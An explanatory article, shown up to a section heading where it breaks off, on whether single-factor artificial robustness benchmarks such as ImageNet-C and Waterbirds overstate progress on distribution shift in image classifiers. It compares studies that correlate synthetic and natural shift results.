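# Do artificial one-factor tests overstate progress on robustness to distribution shift?

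## One-factor robustness tests and the case against relying on them

In machine learning, distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives later. A model is robust to a shift if it stays accurate despite it. Many robustness tests artificially change one property of the data at a time, such as by adding noise to photographs, replacing the background, or reordering the words of a sentence. Scores on several of these tests have risen substantially. Critics argue that this rise overstates progress, because real data differ from training data in many ways at once, and few of those differences are easy to imitate. Defenders answer that the tests isolate causes and that some predict performance on real data.

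The usual example is an image classifier (a program that assigns each picture to a category) that is trained on photographs in which most cows stand on grass and then shown a cow on a beach. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), a study of animal recognition in unfamiliar places, found that recognition systems correctly identified cows on alpine pasture but missed some cows on beaches and misclassified others. A classifier can use grass as a clue to identify cows in training, but that clue is missing on sand. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call such a clue a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label (the correct category) in training but may not do so elsewhere. Other authors call it a spurious correlation.

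Developers usually split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. This cannot expose a shortcut, because any regularity in the training part is also in the test part. Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. Every training star sat in the top right or bottom left of its picture, and every moon in one of the other two corners. A classifier could tell them apart by shape, by position or by counting white pixels (the moons were smaller), and all three rules would do well on a random test split. Their network had learned position, so its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes around.

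### Artificial or natural, one factor or several

People in this debate often merge two distinctions. The first concerns where the shift comes from. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. Images that a researcher renders or generates for that purpose also count as synthetic here. The second distinction concerns how many properties of the data change. A single-factor test changes one property and keeps the rest fixed. Concurrent shifts are shifts in two or more properties at once.

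The best-known tests are both synthetic and single-factor, which is probably why people confuse the two ideas, but all four combinations exist. Adding only blur to a photograph is a synthetic shift of one factor. UrbanCars is a synthetic shift of several factors. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) made it for *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by pasting cars onto city or country backgrounds and placing a second object, such as a fire plug or a cow, beside each car. In the training images, the background and the object each match the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so only 0.25% of the images lack both clues. The test images vary either clue or both.

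Natural shifts of one factor are rarer, because nobody controls what a photograph from the world contains. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OOD-CV-v2*, came close by filtering. They searched the web for pictures of ten kinds of object, such as cars, chairs and boats, in which just one thing was unusual: the object's shape, its pose, its texture, its surroundings or the weather. They then discarded by hand the pictures in which several things were unusual. (Their benchmark also covers partly hidden objects, but those images are synthetic, with animals, plants and people pasted over the object.)

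Wildlife monitoring provides an example of a natural shift in several factors at once. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026) report in *WildIng* that a classifier trained on images from African camera traps, which are cameras triggered by heat or motion, correctly identified 84.77% of African test images but 16.17% of American ones. Backgrounds, lighting and animals all differ between the continents.

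### How ImageNet-C and Waterbirds work

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C, the standard test of this kind for image quality. They started from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and wrote programs for fifteen corruptions:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
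- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies each of its fifteen corruptions at five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of the test set. No version deliberately combines two corruptions, although all the images are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a noisy image is also slightly compressed. The benchmark is in effect fifteen single-factor tests whose results are averaged.

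The averaging needs care, since fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early and fairly weak neural network. For a model *f* and a corruption *c*, with *E* the error rate at severity *s*, the corruption error is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

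The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the mean over the fifteen corruptions, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a later network used in many robustness studies, scored 76.7.

In the first results on ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 had a lower mean corruption error (mCE) than AlexNet. That looks like progress, but ResNet-50 already made only 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), so its lead shrank once the images were corrupted. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative version of the score, which counts only the errors that corruption adds to a model's clean error. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that most of the improvement in mCE came from better general accuracy, and that robustness itself had barely changed.

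Waterbirds is the standard test for a single shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (two kinds of forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

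A classifier that looked only at the background and ignored the bird would be right 95% of the time on data with the training mix, but wrong about every waterbird on land. Average accuracy hides this failure, so Sagawa and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest test accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Their baseline was ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average error on the training data and includes nothing to improve robustness. It reached 97.3% on average, with the groups weighted as in training, and 60.0% in the worst group.

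Methods have improved on that since. They are called robustness interventions, a term that covers any training method, data augmentation or design change meant to improve performance under shift. Sagawa and colleagues' own intervention, group DRO, minimizes the error of the worst group in the training data instead of the average error. In the runs reported in Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), ordinary training had a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%, group DRO 86.3%, and a method that retrains only the network's last layer 92.2%. Alavi's own method, which had exact background swaps to train on, did best at 94.0%. The worst-group accuracy of ordinary training has itself changed by 14 points since 2019, with the same ResNet-50 architecture. It was also unstable in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, where it was 6.7% when they stopped training after one pass through the data. An intervention's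 apparent gain on Waterbirds therefore depends quite heavily on how the comparison model was trained.

### Why researchers change one thing at a time

The main reason to use one-factor tests is that they show what caused a drop in accuracy. If accuracy falls after a researcher adds fog to a photograph and changes nothing else, the fog caused the drop. By contrast, the drop of nearly 69 points on American camera-trap pictures could come from the vegetation, the light or unfamiliar species. Santamaria and colleagues note that in their setting the two lists of species need not even overlap.

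Labeling an artificial test also takes little work. A blurred photograph of a frog is still a photograph of a frog, so ImageNet-C reused ImageNet's labels. Zhao and colleagues had to label 7,983 newly collected images, which took five annotators about 15 minutes per image and around 2,000 hours in all. Some of that time went into marking each object's position in three dimensions, which a plain classification test would not need, but finding and filtering the pictures is slow in any case.

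The tests are also repeatable, since anyone can download ImageNet-C or rerun the programs and get the same corruptions at the same strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a fixed common set would keep researchers from changing the criteria for success or picking favourable results. Control over the images also helps with sample sizes. Sagawa and colleagues could put plenty of waterbirds on land into their test set because they made the pictures themselves. They could not do the same for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are the rare group.

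*Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024) describes a trade-off between control and realism in robustness datasets. Synthetic datasets let researchers set the kind and severity of the shift, but their images lack natural variety or contain changes that nobody expects in use. Realistic collections, such as the WILDS benchmark, contain shifts that do occur, but the strength and often the nature of those shifts are unknown.

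### Four inferences from a rising score

Suppose a new method lowers the error on ImageNet-C or raises worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Strictly, the result applies only to those images. Reading it as progress on robustness in general requires at least one of four further inferences, and the critics' case is clearest when stated as an objection to each.

The most familiar inference from one-factor tests is that gains on artificial data carry over to natural data. Simulated fog stands in for real fog, and pasted backgrounds stand in for the places where birds live. Whether the gains carry over is an empirical question. Taori and colleagues compared 204 models and judged synthetic measures to be at most weakly predictive of robustness on the natural shifts then available. They consider synthetic shifts a good starting point because they are precisely defined and easy to apply to any image.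 They object to stopping there because the changes that matter in practice, such as those in scene composition or lighting, have no precise definition that a programmer could implement.

Even within artificial data, readers may assume that robustness to the tested perturbations extends to untested ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich encouraged this assumption when they wrote that better results on ImageNet-C "should indicate general robustness gains, as the corruptions are diverse and numerous". But *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) observes that ImageNet-C contains no occlusions, translations or rotations. Hendrycks and Dietterich did tell researchers not to train on the fifteen corruptions, warning that this would lead people to overestimate robustness, and supplied four extra corruptions for use during development. They also cited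 an earlier experiment in which training on one type of blur did not help with others.

Good results on factors changed one at a time do not, even in principle, rule out failure when the factors change together. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a self-driving car that enters a region with different driving etiquette, unfamiliar surroundings and new weather all at once. They say most earlier benchmarking studies looked at a single shift. Li and colleagues make the same complaint about Waterbirds: it has one shortcut, while real images have many, and a model that stops relying on one may rely more on another. Alavi shows in a simplified mathematical model that two shortcuts can together outweigh the genuine feature even though reversing either one alone changes no prediction.

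Finally, beating another method on one benchmark is not enough to recommend a method for general use, because the order can reverse even on a benchmark with the same type of shortcut. In Alavi's runs, last-layer retraining beat group DRO on Waterbirds by 92.2% to 86.3%, but group DRO won by 80.1% to 71.9% on a version of Spawrious, another benchmark in which the background is the shortcut. Jeon and colleagues likewise describe a literature in which a method that excels on one dataset may do poorly on another.

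Each inference can fail while the others hold. A network might handle real motion blur as well as simulated blur but still misclassify an object turned on its side. It might handle every perturbation tested on its own, including new ones, but fail when two occur together. A ranking of methods can also be specific to one benchmark, even if every ranked method improves robustness elsewhere.

Evidence against one inference from one-factor tests is not automatically evidence against the others. Less common combinations of shift can help test them separately. Filtered photographs such as those in OOD-CV-v2 change about one factor at a time but use natural changes, so they help test whether results on artificial data carry over to natural data. UrbanCars uses only artificial changes but varies how many clues change, so it helps test whether results for single factors carry over to combined ones.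 If a model with an excellent ImageNet-C score does badly on camera-trap pictures from another continent, several inferences may have failed together, and the result alone will not show which.

### What the tests are for, according to their defenders

Some artificial tests are meant to diagnose particular weaknesses, although much of the criticism treats a robustness score as a forecast of overall performance. *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016) contains 100,000 computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, with nearly a million automatically generated questions about them. It tests visual reasoning rather than distribution shift, but the reasoning behind it applies to both. Every question comes with a small program listing the steps needed to answer it, so a researcher can see whether a system fails at, say, counting or comparing two objects. With ordinary photographs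 and questions, these sources of error are mixed together. Johnson and colleagues state that accuracy on CLEVR "is not an end goal in itself". They expected that a hand-built system with knowledge of CLEVR's simple world could do well on the test and be useless outside it, and they recommended using CLEVR alongside other datasets.

A diagnostic test of this sort can be useful even if it doesn't predict average performance, just as a blood test for iron deficiency is useful even though it doesn't predict lifespan.

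Other faults matter in themselves. Cameras produce noisy images in low light and blurred ones when they move. A manufacturer that knows its product will be used at night has a direct interest in the noise score, whether or not that score predicts performance on rotated objects. Adversarial examples also matter in themselves. These are inputs that someone has altered to make a model fail, often too slightly for a person to notice. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives three reasons to study them. First, attackers exist wherever there is something to gain, such as getting malware past a filter. Second, a deliberate search finds failures that random testing misses. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Third, the gap between people and machines on such inputs measures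 progress separately from ordinary accuracy.

Carlini and colleagues admit that the usual adversarial test, which lets the attacker change each pixel by no more than a small fixed amount, is unlike most real threats. But they argue that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, though a model that passes may still fail under them. On this view, an artificial test is a minimum requirement, and a bad score is much more informative than a good one.

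This is a strong argument for running the tests but a weak one for treating rising scores as general progress, because it is about what failures show, whereas rising scores reflect more passes. The argument also depends on the perturbation being small. A model that fails against a limited attacker will also fail against a stronger one, because the stronger attacker can do everything the limited one can. But a given user may never encounter frosted-glass blur over a whole picture, so a model that fails on it may still be adequate for that user.

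## Comparing many models on artificial and natural shifts

To find out whether gains on artificial data carry over to natural data, researchers can test many models on both and check whether the models that cope well with one also cope well with the other. Taori and colleagues did this with their 204 image classifiers, under 213 test conditions. They counted 78 standard models (ordinary ImageNet training data, no robustness intervention), 86 models with an intervention, and 30 that had learned from far more data than the usual ImageNet training set. (Those counts add up to 194, although their appendix lists and classifies all 204.)

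Most of the 213 conditions are corruptions at different severities. They cover twenty kinds of corruption: the fifteen in ImageNet-C, its four extras and a conversion to greyscale. The other artificial conditions are adversarial attacks and a version of ImageNet with altered artistic style. Against these the researchers set seven natural shifts, of three types:

- Dataset shifts, where someone collected the test images separately. ImageNetV2 repeats the original collection of the ImageNet test set, ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and two more sets consist of single frames from the video collections ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.
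- Consistency shifts, which use the same two video collections. A model gets credit for a frame only if it is also right on every one of up to 20 similar-looking neighbouring frames.
- An adversarially filtered shift, ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

People had checked the labels in all seven, so a perfectly robust classifier should lose very little accuracy on them.

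### Taking ordinary accuracy out of the comparison

Suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary test set to 75% under a shift, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point more accurate under the shift because it started ten points higher. But it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5, so it seems odd to call the second more robust. Accuracy on the ordinary test set is a confounder, a third quantity that distorts the comparison.

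Taori and colleagues could correct for this because, when they plotted each standard model's accuracy under a dataset shift against its ordinary accuracy, the points fell close to a line. Ordinary accuracy accounted for essentially all of the variation between standard models on ImageNetV2 (an *r*² of 1.00), 95% on ObjectNet and on the ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames, and 83% on the YTBB-Robust frames. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. Because a model's ordinary accuracy predicts its accuracy under the shift fairly precisely, robustness can mean doing better than predicted.

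Write acc₁(*f*) for the ordinary accuracy of a model *f* and acc₂(*f*) for its accuracy under the shift. The baseline β(*x*) is the shifted accuracy one would expect from a standard model whose ordinary accuracy is *x*. To obtain it, the researchers fitted a straight line to the standard models after putting both accuracies on a logit scale:

$$\operatorname{logit}\,\beta(x) = a\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b, \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

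The logit scale stretches the two ends, so that going from 95% to 96% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. Effective robustness is the distance above or below the baseline:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

To finish the example, suppose standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually reach 68% under that shift, and those with 90% usually reach 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −4. Real values on ImageNetV2 are much smaller. The most accurate model in the study, EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. A standard model at that level would lose about 8.6 points on ImageNetV2, and this one lost 7.5, so its effective robustness is 1.1 points.

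A high ρ does not make an intervention useful, because a method can raise it by making a model worse. Imagine that an intervention takes a model from 80% to 60% on ordinary data and from 68% to 50% under the shift. If standard models at 60% usually reach 45%, the weakened model has an effective robustness of +5, but it is less accurate than before on both test sets. Relative robustness exposes this. For a model *f*′ made by applying an intervention to *f*, it is simply the change in shifted accuracy:

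$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

In the imagined case τ is −18. A worthwhile intervention needs both numbers to be positive.

The reviewers for NeurIPS, the conference that published the study, found gaps in this scheme. One asked which model should serve as *f* when the intervention is itself a new architecture. The same reviewer doubted that the fitted line was the best way to control for accuracy, because it had already failed on ImageNet-A, where models weaker than a ResNet-50 score close to chance. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least eight on ImageNet-A, so the researchers had to fit two lines. Another reviewer thought a bad fit might be a good sign in a new benchmark, because it would show that the benchmark measures something ordinary accuracy does not.

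### How well artificial tests predicted natural ones

After adjusting for ordinary accuracy, gains on artificial tests mostly did not carry over to ImageNetV2. Taori and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 on images with four of ImageNet-C's corruptions: Gaussian noise, contrast, motion blur and JPEG compression. Its effective robustness was 13.3 points on ImageNet-C, among the highest in the study, but 0.05 points on ImageNetV2. The training also lowered the network's ordinary accuracy by about 3.4 points.

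Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation between models.

ImageNetV2 is only one of the seven natural shifts, and the others differ a lot. The table gives the correlations from the fullest list in Taori and colleagues. The ImageNetV2 figures in that list differ from those above in the last digit.

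| Natural test | Correlation with corruptions | Correlation with adversarial attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, neighbouring frames | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

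The study's conclusion that artificial measures are at most weakly predictive holds for ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but it is too broad for video, where some of the correlations are substantial. One of the NeurIPS reviewers asked for an explanation, which the published paper leaves to future work. A plausible guess is that video frames suffer from compression and some motion blur, which ImageNet-C simulates, whereas it does not simulate the odd angles and settings in ObjectNet.

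Another reviewer objected to ImageNetV2 as the main example because other researchers had just traced most of its accuracy gap to subtle effects of how its makers replicated the original data collection. After the rebuttal, the reviewer partly withdrew the point about the gap but still preferred ObjectNet as the main example. Using ObjectNet would have strengthened the case against artificial tests, since the correlation with robustness to corruptions is close to zero there. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 also varies little across models, with listed values from about −1.4 to 2.1 points. When models differ so little, small measurement errors can hide a real relation, so the test set may partly explain why the correlation of 0.24 is weak.

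The reviewers also complained that every model was an ImageNet model. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that the seven natural shifts are also a selection. None of these shifts isolates night, snow or any other condition that a corruption is meant to copy.

### Extra data and adversarial training

Two groups of models did gain effective robustness on natural shifts, although neither gain was straightforward.

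Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50 (76%), the main ones to beat the baseline on dataset shifts had trained on much more data. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, and a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of the usual 1,000 reached 2.1. Taori and colleagues describe larger and more diverse training data as the only intervention that helped on several natural shifts. But it left most of the accuracy gap in place and did not always work. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images scored −0.23, and five Big Transfer models trained on the full ImageNet collection of nearly 22,000 categories all fell 0.3 to 1.4 points below the baseline. The ResNet-152 had trained on part of that collection, so the data alone cannot explain the difference.

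The researchers also tested whether training on less data would reduce effective robustness. They trained networks on 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32 of the ImageNet training set, and separately on 500, 250 and 125 of its categories. Less data lowered accuracy but did not change effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The experiment does not show whether this is because random samples of one dataset are a poor stand-in for more varied data, or because extra data starts to help only beyond ImageNet's size.

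The second group is adversarially trained models, which learn from adversarial examples. They did well on the consistency shifts, where a model must be right on every frame in a run of nearly identical ones. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ by small changes, which adversarial training prepares a model to handle.

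Most of them were still less accurate on those videos than ordinary models. Among versions of ResNet-50, which can be compared fairly with the original network, adversarial training gave an average effective robustness of 4.3 points and a relative robustness of −8.5 on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 3.9 and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. The accuracy of these models fell less than expected, but it started low, so a user who wanted correct answers on video would usually have done better with the original network. EfficientNet-L2 NoisyStudent was again the exception at high accuracy, at 2.4 and 7.4 points above the baseline on the two video sets. It was trained on 300 million extra images using self-training, in which a model learns partly from labels that another model has assigned.

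### Choosing corruptions that do not duplicate each other

The low correlations might result more from ImageNet-C's selection of corruptions than from a weakness of artificial tests in general. Taori and colleagues conclude that averaging many corruptions does not give a good overall measure, but they leave open whether particular corruptions predict particular natural shifts.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, proposed a way of checking the selection. They say that two corruptions overlap if becoming robust to one also makes a network robust to the other. To measure this for corruptions *c*₁ and *c*₂, they train three copies of the same network. Copy *m*₁ sees training images with *c*₁, copy *m*₂ sees images with *c*₂, and a standard copy *s* sees only clean images. Each copy then gets a robustness score for each corruption,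 which is the share of its clean accuracy that it keeps:

$$R_c^m = \frac{A_c}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

The overlap score compares how much training on the *other* corruption helps with how much training on the corruption itself helps, and averages the two directions:

$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_{c_2}^{m_1}-R_{c_2}^{s}}{R_{c_2}^{m_2}-R_{c_2}^{s}}+\frac{R_{c_1}^{m_2}-R_{c_1}^{s}}{R_{c_1}^{m_1}-R_{c_1}^{s}}\right)\right\}$$

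For example, suppose the standard copy keeps 40% of its accuracy under noise, the noise-trained copy keeps 90%, and the blur-trained copy keeps 60%. Training on blur therefore adds 20 points and training on noise adds 50, a ratio of 0.4. If the ratio for the reverse case, training on noise and testing on blur, is 0.25, the overlap is about 0.33. A corruption's overlap with itself is 1, and two corruptions have an overlap of 0 if training on either one doesn't help with the other.

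Laugros and colleagues computed the score for every pair of corruptions in ImageNet-C, using a tenth of ImageNet's categories, and got very similar results for two different architectures. The three kinds of noise overlapped heavily with each other, as did the wider group of corruptions that damage fine texture (noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression). ImageNet-C therefore partly counts the same ability several times. A method that helps a network tolerate damaged texture gets credit on about half of the fifteen corruptions, while one that helps it tolerate changes in brightness gets credit on only one.

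This affects the measured gains of published methods. Compared with a standard ResNet-50, four methods with good ImageNet-C results lowered corruption error by 10 to 22 points on the eight corruptions that overlap most, and by 5 to 10 points on the other seven.

They also found two corruptions that have no overlap with any of the fifteen in ImageNet-C. One paints a plain border around the picture, and the other hides part of it behind a plain square. Three of the four methods did worse than the standard network on both. With a border, the standard network's corruption error was 53, and theirs were between 56 and 60. Only the fourth method, AugMix, did better than the standard network on the border (50), and it matched the standard network on the square. So a method can improve a network's average over fifteen artificial tests and still make it slightly worse on another artificial test.

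The same group then used the overlap score to test whether a better selection of corruptions would predict performance on natural shifts. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, built benchmarks from different selections, and tested 21 models on these benchmarks and on five natural test sets. The mean correlation between artificial and natural results rose from 0.668 to 0.748 as the benchmarks covered more categories with more corruptions from each. The correlation for ImageNet-C was 0.702.

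This supports the defenders of artificial tests, with some reservations. The benchmark with the lower correlation had 6 corruptions and the one with the higher correlation had 18. Averaging over more tests gives a steadier measure, so the choice of categories may not explain the whole rise. The sample is also small. With 21 models, a single correlation of 0.70 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.38 to 0.87, by the usual approximation. The comparison between benchmarks is more precise, because the same models were tested on all of them, but a difference of 0.05 from ImageNet-C is still small.

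### Why one group found 0.70 and another 0.24

Both teams asked whether corruption benchmarks predict performance on natural shifts, and their answers seem to conflict. Most of the disagreement probably arises because they correlated different quantities.

The 2021 study uses the drop in accuracy from clean to shifted data. Ranking models by this drop assumes that all standard models lose the same number of points whatever their clean accuracy, so that β(*x*) is *x* minus a constant. Taori and colleagues list accuracies that contradict this. Averaged over their corruptions, AlexNet falls from 56.5% to 21.6% and a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 41.6%, drops of about 35 points each. But PNASNet-5-Large, another standard model that nobody had tried to make robust, falls from 82.7% to 61.8%, a drop of 21 points. If more accurate models also lose less on natural shifts, then drops on corruptions and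 drops on natural data will correlate even if no model has any robustness beyond what its accuracy predicts.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* treats the ordinary accuracies of its models as comparable, which would remove the problem. But in the list by Taori and colleagues, the ordinary accuracies of models of the same sort range from about 62% to 84%, which is wide enough to matter.

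A similar dispute over video suggests that correcting for ordinary accuracy can have a large effect. Gu and colleagues had earlier found correlations near 0.95 between robustness to colour changes and robustness across video frames. Taori and colleagues made this correction and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. They also attribute the difference partly to their video sets, which had been checked much more strictly for blur and wrong labels, so the correction may not account for the whole fall.

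The correlations also depend on which models are included. Taori and colleagues left out standard models and pooled everything else, including adversarially trained models. In that pool, robustness to fog and to changes in contrast correlated negatively with robustness on the neighbouring-frame tests, at about −0.5 to −0.6. The adversarially trained models alone probably produce this pattern, because they do well on neighbouring frames and badly on changes in contrast. It seems unlikely that coping with fog makes a model worse at video. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the correlation with corruption robustness was 0.35 for the whole pool and 0.76 among models with interventions other than adversarial training. The choice of subgroup within one collection of models can therefore change the result by about as much as the two teams' results differ.

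The two measures also suit different purposes. The uncorrected correlation of 0.70 is relevant to someone choosing between finished models, who wants the most accurate one under the shift, whether that accuracy comes from robustness or from general quality. However, ordinary test accuracy is already available and predicts performance on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet extremely well. Judging whether a decade of work on robustness has produced anything beyond better classifiers requires the corrected correlation, which is low on those two test sets.

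### Real weather in street scenes

More recently, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) examined a different task, semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns every pixel of a picture to a category such as road or pedestrian. The researchers tested models trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, on Cityscapes images with the fifteen ImageNet-C corruptions at medium severity. They then tested the same models on ACDC, which contains photographs of similar streets at night or in real fog, rain or snow.

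This comparison favors artificial tests more than the ObjectNet one does, because the natural shift is mainly in weather or light, the kind of scene stays roughly constant, and several of the corruptions imitate those conditions. The correlation between mean performance on the artificial and real images was 0.759. Each model's worst result on any single corruption predicted its performance on ACDC slightly better than the mean did.

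Agreement varied between individual conditions. The correlation between performance on artificial snow and in real snow was 0.867, even though the two look different to a person. For fog, it was only 0.349. Artificial frost, which lays a semi-transparent picture of ice over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. Performance on the brightness corruption had a correlation of only 0.270 with performance at night, perhaps because the corruption makes pictures lighter.

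Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding from the overall figure that researchers need not photograph shifted conditions. Their correlation of 0.759 uses raw segmentation scores, without subtracting what a model's score on clean Cityscapes images would predict, so it has the same problem as the uncorrected figures for classifiers: better models probably do better on everything. A carmaker worried about fog would also learn little from the fog test, however well the fifteen corruptions do on average. The results do give reason to use the average as a quick first ranking of models for bad weather.

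### Correlation across models and the effect of training

Even a high and properly corrected correlation would not show that making a model robust to a corruption also makes it robust to a natural shift. Models differ in architecture, training data and many other ways, and any of these differences could improve both results.

Of all the corruptions Taori and colleagues tested, brightness and colour saturation had the highest correlations with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, at 0.56 and 0.55. If the relation were causal, training a network on images with altered brightness or saturation should help on ImageNetV2. The team had trained a ResNet-50 on each kind of image, and the two networks' effective robustness was −0.28 and −0.27, barely different from the baseline's −0.36. The saturation-trained network had become robust to changes in saturation, which lowered its accuracy by only 1 point,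 compared with 12 for the baseline. On video, it still lost 18 points, compared with 19 for the baseline.

(Those two correlations are themselves fragile. They come from the published ImageNet-C image files. When the researchers generated the same corruptions with their own code, the correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.35.)

So a corruption test might help someone choose between existing models but stop being informative once developers train for it, because such training raises the score without changing whatever made it predictive. The overlap score provides better evidence of cause here, since Laugros and colleagues train on one corruption and measure the effect on another, although both corruptions are artificial.

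A weak correlation across a mixed pool of models does not prove that training on artificial shifts never helps on natural images, because it can hide a few methods that work among many that don't. On single frames from YTBB-Robust, the ResNet-50 that Taori and colleagues trained on JPEG-compressed images was 6.3 points more accurate than the same network trained without corruptions, and the one trained on Gaussian noise was 4.0 points more accurate. Both also had positive effective robustness there, but the gains were not consistent across the other natural shifts.

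## Artificial training changes that helped on real images

The best evidence that artificial training changes can help on natural images comes from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020). Dan Hendrycks, who led the team, is one of the two makers of ImageNet-C. The paper used new test sets and a new training method to challenge the pessimistic conclusions of Taori and colleagues' study, an early version of which had appeared in late 2019.

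They tested seven hypotheses. Four name something that might improve robustness: larger models, self-attention (layers that let distant parts of an image influence each other), pretraining on more data, and varied data augmentation. The other three are more sceptical:

- Networks rely too much on texture, which makes them fragile.
- Ordinary accuracy alone determines accuracy on natural shifts.
- Artificial interventions do not help on natural shifts.

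### Renditions, blur, shopfronts and clothes

The team used four sets of natural images:

- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions (paintings, sculptures, cartoons and so on) of objects from 200 ImageNet categories.
- Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs that came out blurred.
- StreetView StoreFronts asks what type of business a shopfront belongs to. The training pictures come from North America, and the test pictures come from other years, an older camera or France.
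- DeepFashion Remixed asks which garments a picture shows. The test pictures vary the garment's size, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom.

Their new augmentation, DeepAugment, passes a training photograph through a neural network designed to reproduce images, for example after compressing them. It randomly damages that network during the process, with changes such as setting some weights or internal signals to zero or flipping their signs. The resulting picture usually still shows the same object, but with strange colours, textures and edges. The classifier trains on these pictures along with the originals. The team also combined DeepAugment with AugMix, which applies several short chains of simple edits to a photograph and blends the results.

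An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of ImageNet-R. Training with DeepAugment lowered this to 57.8%, and adding AugMix lowered it to 53.2%. The extra training pictures were all distorted versions of ImageNet's own images, so the network got better at classifying paintings and sculptures without any new examples of them. It still misclassified more than half of the renditions, compared with about 8% of ordinary photographs from the same categories.

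The blur results are more useful for judging artificial tests, because ImageNet-C includes simulated blur. On its four kinds of blur, the combined method reduced average error from 65% to 45%. On the real blurry photographs, it reduced error from 58.7% to 51.7%. The gain carried over to the real photographs, but it was only about a third as large (7 percentage points instead of 20).

The artificial augmentations did not help on French shopfronts or on clothing. The French result is unsurprising, because the signs are in another language and the buildings look different, and distorting the texture of North American shopfronts doesn't teach a network about those differences.

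Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that some methods reliably help when texture or local image statistics (the fine patterns formed by neighbouring pixels) change, but not with certain other shifts, such as geographic ones. No method they tested helped with every shift, and they urged researchers to study several shifts at once. Their results show that artificial interventions can help on natural images, but they don't justify treating a better corruption score as general progress.

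### Why both sides can cite ImageNet-R

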